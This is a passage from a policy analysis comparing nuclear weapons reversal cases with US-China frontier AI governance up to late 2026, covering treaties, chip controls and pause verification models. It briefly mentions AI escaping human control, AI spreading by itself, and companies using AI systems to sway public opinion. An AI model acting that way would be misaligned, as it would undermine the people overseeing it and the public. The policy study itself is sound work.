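Military force had the strongest effect. With other factors held constant, the estimates imply that a state that had been the target of force had nearly three times the odds of cutting back its plants and nearly twice the odds of expanding them. Petrovics concludes that cooperation works better than coercion, because force risks making things worse. That is a reasonable judgement about risk, but no other policy in the study did as much as force to bring about cuts. The evidence that threats backfire is also thin. States expanded their plants after 23 percent of the years in which they faced a military threat, but that is only six of 26 years.

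The two studies are hard to compare because Mehta asks whether a state ended its pursuit, while Petrovics counts any reduction in plants. By Petrovics's measure, the United States has cut back in 19 separate years, France in 13 and Britain in 11, the highest totals of any country, yet all three still have nuclear weapons. A state that closes an old plant because it has enough plutonium has not reversed its stance.

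In *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, Mattiacci and Jones (2016) used a multistate model, which treats a country as being in one of several conditions, such as having no programme, pursuing a weapon, possessing one or having reversed, and estimates what makes each move between them more likely. They found that latency makes states more likely to pursue and acquire the bomb, and also more likely to give it up. They suggest that a state that can restart easily risks less by stopping. This agrees with the five weapons cases, in which every state kept some means of restarting. Retained latency therefore predicts reversal, but the reversal may not last.

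They also found that the NPT and the institutions around it discourage states without a programme from starting one, but make states that already have a programme less likely to reverse. One plausible reason is that once most governments have decided a bomb is not worth breaking the rules for, those still working on one are the most determined. Sweden and South Africa do not contradict this, as both ended their weapons work before they joined the treaty.

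The result is also compatible with more favourable views of the treaty, since a treaty can do a great deal to prevent programmes even if it does little to end them. Coe et al. argue that the treaty has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, because the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to force a few states to comply while most complied voluntarily in exchange for benefits. They tested this against how the two superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or broke it.

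Researchers disagree about what a state gains by keeping latency. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, finds that states can use the threat of building a bomb to win concessions from Washington, but only if they have a moderate amount of latency. Sweden seems to have been in that range in the early 1960s, since American officials hoped that a seat in the Geneva talks would help persuade it to renounce the bomb. Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, find that latency attracts coercion from other states and does not deter them. If they are right, a government that gives up the bomb should also give up the plants that provide its latency, but few governments have wanted to.

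### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India was for a time as close to reversal as Sweden. Prime Minister Shastri opposed an arsenal, the head of the atomic energy commission halted the explosives project, and Mehta finds that American incentives briefly persuaded the government to suspend its pursuit. Both countries also compromised by letting research continue under a harmless-sounding name, "protection research" in Sweden and a "peaceful" explosive in India. In Sweden, the years of delay made the alternatives more attractive. But India had a hostile neighbour, China, that had just acquired the bomb, and it had no ally whose weapons could replace its own. Its nuclear scientists were also much more united behind the project than Sweden's officers. India tested a device in 1974 and became an openly armed state in 1998.

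India is also a difficult case for Petrovics. The United States was its leading supplier of nuclear technology from 1955 to 1965, an arrangement Homi Bhabha had lobbied for. In the appendix to Petrovics' study, India expanded its plants in nine years and never cut them back. Cooperation may help on average, but it also gave India some of the means to build a bomb.

Pakistan faced an armed India and likewise had no nuclear ally pledged to protect it. The United States opposed its programme but wanted its help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Harold Brown, then the American defense secretary, said Washington still objected but would "set that aside for the time being". The historian Hal Brands quotes the remark in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), a set of reviews of recent nuclear scholarship. According to research discussed there, American officials then tried to persuade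 Pakistan, as they did Israel and South Africa, to hide its weapons and not test them. This limited the damage, but it also showed that a state could sometimes outlast American pressure if Washington needed it for something else.

North Korea had several of the conditions that are supposed to bring about reversal. It had new leaders in 1994 and 2011, and outsiders offered it rewards and imposed penalties. According to Ford, it announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, after inspectors had caught it doing undeclared work with plutonium, and suspended that decision in June. It left in January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. Talks in 2005 broke down, and it tested its first bomb the next year.

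Petrovics estimates that a cooperative package in 2005, with security assurances and help with civilian nuclear power, would have raised the probability of a North Korean cutback by 25 percent. This seems optimistic. A 1994 deal had already promised North Korea two power reactors in return for freezing its plutonium plants, and the enrichment that American officials later raised with its government came after the deal. An estimate based on the average of many states may not fit one as unusual as North Korea.

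New leaders, inducements and latency therefore all occurred in states that kept going, so they cannot be enough to bring about reversal. The three states that built the bomb had no substitute for it, and their leaders and nuclear establishments came to agree on having the bomb. This makes it more likely that value, substitutes and constituencies matter, and that the seven reversals don't share them just by coincidence. Three nuclear cases are still a small sample, and they are weak evidence about whaling or refrigerants.

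### Ukraine and Libya

Inducements were a large part of why Ukraine and Libya reversed course. Ukraine inherited the third largest nuclear stockpile in the world in 1991, but HCSS notes that it did not have operational control of the weapons. Ukraine could have used them to start an independent programme, but that would have been expensive and angered both Russia and the United States. The arsenal was worth less to Ukraine than its size suggests, and Ukraine gave it up in exchange for money, treaty membership and security assurances.

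In December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed after secret talks with the United States and Britain to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Mehta uses Libya and China as her two short illustrations. Libya's nuclear programme had run for decades without coming close to a bomb, and sanctions had hurt the economy, so Gaddafi could trade something of little use for better relations with the West.

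Neither state became a leading campaigner. Both had bargained for something specific, and persuading other countries to disarm would not have helped them get it. This supports the view that inducements explain why states give up a technology much better than they explain why states campaign against it. Kazakhstan fits this view less well, because it gave up inherited nuclear weapons under an agreement similar to Ukraine's but later joined the treaty that bans them and became one of its more active supporters. The Soviet Union had tested hundreds of bombs in Kazakhstan, so the country had its own victims to represent.

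Libya and Ukraine both met with disaster afterward. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Peace Magazine's *Disarming Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes other governments as choosing between becoming a "South Africa", safer and richer after disarming, and becoming a "Libya".

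It is unclear whether nuclear weapons would have saved Libya or Ukraine. Libya never had a bomb, and an uprising at home and foreign air strikes together brought down Gaddafi. Ukraine would have needed years to gain control of its missiles, and Russia and the United States opposed this. But governments deciding today can see only what happened to the countries that disarmed. North Korea's foreign ministry said in 2011 that the Libyan deal had been a way to disarm the country before attacking it.

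Inducements will probably become less persuasive for other reasons too. Bell et al. (2023) argue that the United States is becoming less able to make non-proliferation deals and to keep them, and will have to offer more for each one. Mehta counts the agreement Iran accepted in 2015 as a success for inducements, but the United States left it three years later. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* also warns that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation on which the NPT has depended. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* argues that rivalry makes the means to build a bomb easier to buy, because competing suppliers find it harder to agree on whom to refuse.

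Restraint also depends on what other treaty members do. Kaplow analysed weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the NPT and its related institutions were more likely to pursue the bomb when there had been more violations in recent years. Russia's conduct may have a similar effect, although Kaplow's study does not cover it. The Loop's *Nuclear future* lists Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia and Sweden as NPT members that Russia has recently threatened with nuclear weapons, directly or indirectly.

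Ukraine's safety after it disarmed depended on Russia keeping its word. South Africa did not have to rely on such a promise. Its leaders gave up the bomb after Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops, and they asked for no security guarantee in return.

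## Where the leading AI states stand on restrictions

As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China has reversed its stance on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both are still building these models, and neither has given any up or capped their capabilities. The two governments have agreed to talk about the risks, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans involved in major military decisions. The United States also restricts China's supply of advanced chips, which limits a rival rather than itself. Britain is asking other countries to agree that humans must always control AI, although it has no dedicated AI law.

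### The dialogue and the incident channel

The leaders of the United States and China first agreed to official talks on AI in 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the leaders affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* ("A turning point for Chinese and American AI?"; 陈, 2026), a Chinese state television report, recounts these events. When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold new talks.

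On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. He made the proposal in talks held during a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

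The US and Chinese governments announced on 26 September that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it "artificial intelligence".

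The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that in mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Kevin Rudd, the global head of the Asia Society, told Chinese television that he understood the channel was already operating.

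Supporters compare the channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline may have made war less likely, but it did not limit weapons. The new channel does not limit AI models either, so both governments could accept it without giving anything up.

### The Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November, before Trump and Xi met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans contained no commitment to slow AI development.

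The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the dialogue they had promised for November. EconoTimes reported two days before the summit that this round was still due, and the results Bessent described afterwards came from the leaders' meeting.

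The main result concerned military AI. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. This extends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other large operations. However, Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others only of major ones. The narrower version would not cover a drone that picks its own target in a battle already under way. Human involvement could also mean little more than an officer approving a computer-generated list of targets. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

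Of everything the two states have accepted, this comes closest to a reversal, because it rules out something an army might one day want to do. But neither state is known to have let AI launch a major operation by itself, so neither had to stop anything. The United States gave up little with its pledge on anti-satellite tests for a similar reason.

Armed forces also have reasons to keep people involved. In September CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because of a false intelligence report, written with a chatbot's help, that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer checked the report just in time. 陈 retells the story, and Chinese state television has an interest in publicising an American mistake, but the episode shows why a commander might want the rule whatever China does.

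### Global rules

The Trump administration is willing to make arrangements with China but opposes international regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

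China presents itself as a supporter of global rules. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. These proposals call for safety, human control and sharing the technology with developing countries, but they do not limit how capable models may become. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source AI. China's diplomacy may therefore spread the technology as much as it restrains it. China is not campaigning in the sense used for the seven cases, because it has not accepted a limit on frontier AI that it could press on others.

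Since 2023, China has required companies to register chatbots and similar services with the authorities before offering them to the public there. The rules mainly restrict the content these services may produce, and they leave companies free to train more powerful models.

In Washington in September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should each develop their own strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's account in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. He also said humans must keep control of AI. The first remark was probably aimed at American chip controls, although the account does not mention them.

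The two states have also taken different positions at the United Nations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. In December 2023 the General Assembly passed its first resolution on them, which asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States voted for it and China abstained. In 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a similar resolution, and China abstained again. More than 150 countries voted in favour each time.

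China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. A weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it was launched. Few weapons that an army would want to buy fit that description. Like the American pledge on satellites, the ban China supports would barely affect its own programmes. In the Shenzhen understanding, a year after the American vote of 2025, Trump privately promised Xi something close to what his diplomats had declined to discuss in a forum open to every country.

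### American rules at home

On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The Accord affects how companies check themselves but does not forbid them to build anything, and a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

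Members of Congress want to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing and allow the government to block dangerous models, and all three would leave stricter state laws in place. They differ in how much control they would give the government:

| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
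|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | One Republican supports it | Government evaluators work inside companies, developers are liable if their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and the government may limit how fast capabilities grow |

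The last power in the SAFE AI Act would be the closest thing in American law to a reversal, but the Act would allow the government to set a limit without requiring one. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed. None of the three proposals is law.

### Britain's campaign

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and plans to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

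Britain has little to give up. Its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and the government could not hold back frontier AI by restricting the firms it controls. Britain's main asset is the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which tests leading American models, sometimes before release. Canada was in a similar position on landmines.

Unlike Canada, Britain has not yet bound itself. In September a parliamentary committee called for an AI bill, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now, Britain is asking other states to make a promise that it has not put into its own law.

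Burnham has also chosen a harder forum than Canada's group of like-minded governments. An agreement in the G20 would include the United States and China, the states that matter most, but the group works by consensus, so either could block it. The United States has already asked the group to leave AI alone.

### What the leading states have at stake

Companies are spending far more on AI than the makers of CFCs ever had at risk. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than 3 trillion dollars to future spending by late October, including leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The spending planned for 2026 is easier to interpret. Figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) put capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet,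 Microsoft and Meta at up to about 740 billion dollars, compared with about 410 billion in 2025. By comparison, the Montreal limits were estimated to cost Americans 21 billion dollars.

These figures overstate what a limit on frontier AI would cost, because data centres can earn money by running existing models. But investors have paid for growth, and a limit would lower their expectations. Lenders would also lose if AI earned less than expected, since the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than 300 billion dollars of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

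Chinese companies spend less, but the state has made AI central to its economic plans. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. That August, the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027.

Both armed forces also want the technology. In early 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy to make the military "AI-first" in training, intelligence and combat. 陈 quotes him as saying that the United States had to win the race. A state that sees a technology as decisive in war is in a very different position from the one the United States was in when it gave up biological weapons.

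### Chip controls

The strongest restriction now in force is the United States' control on exports of advanced chips to China. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of these chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. Bessent said in November that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy under licence. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department extended the controls to chips in other countries' data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

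The controls may slow Chinese companies considerably. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as the country built up its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

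Chip controls are meant to lock in an American lead. The NPT does something similar for the nuclear powers, but it offers the other members something in return. The United States has made China no such offer. It could offer to ease the controls if China accepted limits on its own models, but the controls were not under discussion in September, when the incident channel was.

### Who wants limits

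Some of the companies that build frontier AI have called for restraint. On 30 November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI do what its developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The effect on the wider race will probably be small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

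DuPont's change of position in 1986 shows how much one large producer can matter, although a company's pause is not a state's reversal. Like DuPont, AI developers that slow down on their own have a reason to want rules that also bind their competitors. OpenAI has shown interest in more modest measures, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had discussed a "red telephone" between Washington and Beijing.

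Other parts of the industry resist limits. Groups funded by AI companies campaigned in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Nvidia has an interest in selling chips to as many countries as possible. The administration is divided on chip controls, and Bessent has had to play down his differences with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Its position on the models themselves is clearer. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This argument makes every risk from AI a reason to build it faster, and none of the seven technologies had such a useful argument in its favour by the time its state gave it up.

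The midterm elections may strengthen those who favour restrictions. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI decided few races, but the industry's campaign groups did badly, groups favouring AI safety did well, and strong legislation had become much more likely. Any bill would still need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

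Few of the voters' complaints were about the most capable models. Congress could respond with laws on chatbots, jobs and electricity prices and leave frontier AI alone. Public anger sometimes spreads from one technology to another, as it did in 1969 from chemical weapons to biological ones. But the Pentagon and the largest American companies want frontier AI far more than the armed forces wanted biological weapons.

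China has no comparable public contest. Its leading developers, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, need the government's approval and share its aim of catching up with the United States. Whether China accepts limits would therefore depend mostly on Xi and the officials around him, much as South Africa's disarmament depended on de Klerk.

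## Which of the conditions hold for AI

In all seven cases the technology had a weak or divided constituency, and the state had something to gain by campaigning. The United States and China would both have reason to campaign if they ever gave up frontier AI, since each would be safer if the other stopped too. But AI's constituency is strong in both countries, though less united in the United States. Most of the other conditions are missing as well:

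| Condition | United States | China | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or falling value | No | No | A collapse in investment, or a belief that nobody could control the systems |
| A substitute | No | No | Existing or specialised models that are good enough for most purposes |
| Weak or divided constituency | Partly | No | More companies asking for limits, or doubts in the armed forces |
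| Reduced threat | No | No | A lasting improvement in relations |
| New leader or government | Partly | No | A new American president in January 2029 |
| Outside inducements | No | No | Only an offer from one to the other |
| Public opposition | Partly | Little sign of it | A serious accident, or heavy job losses |
| Retained latency | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Gains from campaigning | Yes | Yes | A belief that one side could win outright |

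### Value, substitutes and leverage

AI's value to both governments is rising, as their companies' spending and their armed forces' plans show. Leaders might still come to value the most capable systems less if they decided that nobody could control them, because a weapon is worth little to an owner who cannot control it.

Armies that gave up chemical and biological weapons could use conventional ones for most purposes, but AI has no close substitute in business or war, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). The nearest substitutes for more capable models are the models that companies already sell and specialised systems such as those that drive cars. If these did most of what customers wanted, states would give up less by limiting more capable models.

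No outside power has the leverage over Washington or Beijing that the United States had over Sweden. The few foreign companies that make advanced chips, or the machines for producing them, are mostly in places that rely on American protection, so they are more likely to help Washington press China than to press Washington.

Public concern is a more promising condition, at least in the United States. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, people there and in Britain would plausibly support limits on AI development, though there is little data on most countries. But Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects AI companies to lobby against limits and warns that they may also use their own AI systems to win the public over.

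Both countries would keep a great deal of latency under any agreement. The weights (trained parameters) of a leading open model take up about a terabyte and fit on a small disk. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, because developers make many copies during training and nobody can prove that none survives. Mattiacci and Jones found that states were more willing to give up nuclear weapons programs they could easily restart, so latency should make an AI limit easier to sign, but it would also make the limit harder to trust.

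### A danger that both sides share

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) identify three dangers in a race between the United States and China: the rival might win, the race might start a war, or people might lose control of the AI. Loss of control would threaten the winner too. In this respect AI resembles the ozone problem, in which CFCs did the same harm whoever released them.

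The resemblance between AI and ozone depletion does not extend to the rewards of being first. No country could hope to dominate the others by being first to destroy the ozone layer, but the first to build superintelligence might hope to. A government may race if it puts the chance of losing control at one percent, but want a treaty if it puts the chance at thirty percent. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and they advise Washington not to provoke it.

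Governments have not agreed on how dangerous AI is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them note that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, after which most governments agreed that nuclear weapons were terribly dangerous.

### Splitting off narrow uses

Nixon could give up biological weapons with little loss because his officials had separated them from chemical ones. AI is harder to divide because the same models, training methods and chips serve civilians and soldiers. *The Tragedy of Productivity* rates limiting only military AI as extremely difficult.

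Governments can still limit particular uses of AI, as the United States and China did in November with major military decisions. They give up little by doing so, but outsiders cannot easily see whether an officer or a program chose a target. Limits on scale are easier to check, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large buildings, but they affect every use of the model, so governments give up more by accepting them. The pledge on anti-satellite tests was unusual because it required little sacrifice and was easy to check.

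### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The fullest proposal for a limit on scale is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that expects superintelligence to escape human control if companies build it soon. They cite experts who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and argue that no government would accept such a risk from a nuclear plant.

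Their draft bans any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Two open models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the ceiling, respectively. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and members could use sanctions or other means of disruption against a state that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

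Limits on computing would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² a little over four years from now, and its developer could train it without permission. Barnett cites estimates of up to sixty times a year, which would shorten the four years to about thirteen months. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

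Checking research is the hardest part. The people able to advance the frontier probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, so inspectors could interview them and rely on whistleblowers. Inspectors could also monitor computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). But if AI systems take over the research, interviews will reveal much less. Permitted research may also be hard to tell from banned research, as it was with biological weapons.

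The obstacles are political as well as technical. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to enforce limits on chips, such as tracking and on-site inspections, but assesses only their technical feasibility, leaving out legal disputes and sovereignty. Similar concerns helped to defeat the inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency. So far, governments have gone little further than the American-Chinese channel for reporting incidents.

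### How long a pause could last: a worked example

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in AI development as a game between two countries, one six months behind the other. Both agree to stop making their AI more capable, but either may cheat in secret. If the follower cheats from the start, it needs 12 months to catch the paused leader. It takes longer than six months because 81 percent of the follower's progress came from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer.

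Both countries keep building data centres during the pause, and the model assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause therefore catches up in 5.74 months, although its visible lag has not changed.

Gan gives each outcome a value. Survival is worth 1 to a country and full control of the future a further 4. If both comply, each expects half the control, has a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and pays 0.2 for the delay:

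0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

If both race, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 60 percent and development costs 0.8:

0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

A country that cheats and gets away with it takes full control, with an 80 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe:

0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme, and both are back to a race worth 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detection reaches 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to reach that 32 percent sooner, which costs more:

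| Month of the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9 the agreement is worth less than a race, so both countries would rather race than pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that date to month 31.8, while doubling the cost means the agreement never starts. If the treaty also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, the date moves to month 25.5.

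Gan chose these values for illustration, and no evidence supports the figures for survival and control, so the dates are not forecasts. The model includes the financial cost of inspections but not the secrets they expose, which often worry governments more. With a 32 percent chance of detection, a cheat would escape notice about two times in three, which few defence ministries would accept. The more robust result is that a pause becomes harder to police every month if chips keep accumulating, so a treaty would do better to limit the number of chips too.

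Closer rivals have less time to reach an agreement. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at Gan's standard monitoring cost the two could not start an agreement. American chip controls make a treaty easier to police by keeping China's computing power down, but they also make it harder for China to sign because they look like an attempt to lock in the American lead.

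The model also bears on whether one country could stop alone, as Nixon did with biological weapons. If the leader pauses for 12 months while the follower races, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent from a joint pause of the same length. But these figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. Without that assumption, the risk is 94 percent if the leader pauses alone and 99 percent if both countries race.

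### When a limit should end

Finke examined eight arms control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. None includes conditions for ending the agreement once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover how a single dissatisfied member may leave. An agreement to limit AI needs such conditions, because its members would be giving up large benefits and would want to know when they could have them.

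Finke proposes a five-year limit on AI training. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement catching up, a member could withdraw with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

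A five-year agreement would run much longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's example, so it would need cheaper monitoring or a cap on chips to last its term. Past withdrawals from treaties are also discouraging. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted to build missile defences, which the treaty had restricted since 1972.

### Reassuring a rival

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a case with no limit, where the United States seems likely to build AI that could overpower other countries and a rival might attack first to prevent it. They ask whether Washington could convince the rival that it would not use its lead to threaten the rival's survival. The restraint they describe is not a reversal, because the United States would keep the technology.

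One difficulty is the power shift. Breaking a promise may do a government serious harm today, but it might do little harm to a state that had become more powerful than all the others. The other difficulty is the type shift, in which a government's goals change with its leaders. American policy on landmines has changed under every president since Bill Clinton, so a rival would have good reason to worry about such a shift.

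Spending money to show good intentions would not help much, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend it too. Patell and Guest see more promise in penalties that apply only if a country breaks its word. For example, the United States could place many of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely, and the host country could seize them if it attacked. Another idea is to build AI systems that cannot or will not help with such an attack. Nobody knows how to do this reliably, and a rival could not rule out a hidden system that lacked this restriction.

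Some analysts conclude that reassuring a rival is very hard if it is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. Reassurance is more feasible if the rival doubts that such power is possible, or that Washington would get it or use it. Smaller steps might then be enough, such as giving Congress more say over a first strike. Ukraine's experience after 1994 is a reason for caution, since Russia broke its written assurances even without a shift in power on this scale.

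### Losing the ability to stop

Barnett, who is also a main contributor to the draft agreement, asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. *The Closing Window* lists fifteen developments that would make this harder and rates how reversible each is. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse: efficiency gains, new methods that need much less computing power, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of AI that can spread by itself.

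Much of the concern comes from the gap between the chips needed to train a model and those needed to run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can then run it. Governments can find the large training sites, but once a dangerous model exists, they would have to watch small sites too.

The political obstacles on the list are easier to reverse. Governments that refuse inspections can change their minds, and companies can lose influence. But by the time governments are willing to set a limit, advances in the technology may have made it unenforceable. Delay worked in Sweden's favour because Erlander was putting off building the bomb, whereas AI companies go on building while today's governments put off a limit.

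Barnett therefore recommends modest steps now: tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places, developing ways to monitor chip use, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and exchanging information with China. These steps would not restrict AI, so a government unsure about the danger could take them. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, which makes the argument for urgency hard to test.

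### The dispute over historical comparison

Many scholars doubt that we can learn much about AI from past weapons, and Hatz collects their objections. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, while a nuclear weapon has only one. It is software, which is easy to copy and hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments disagree about its risks.

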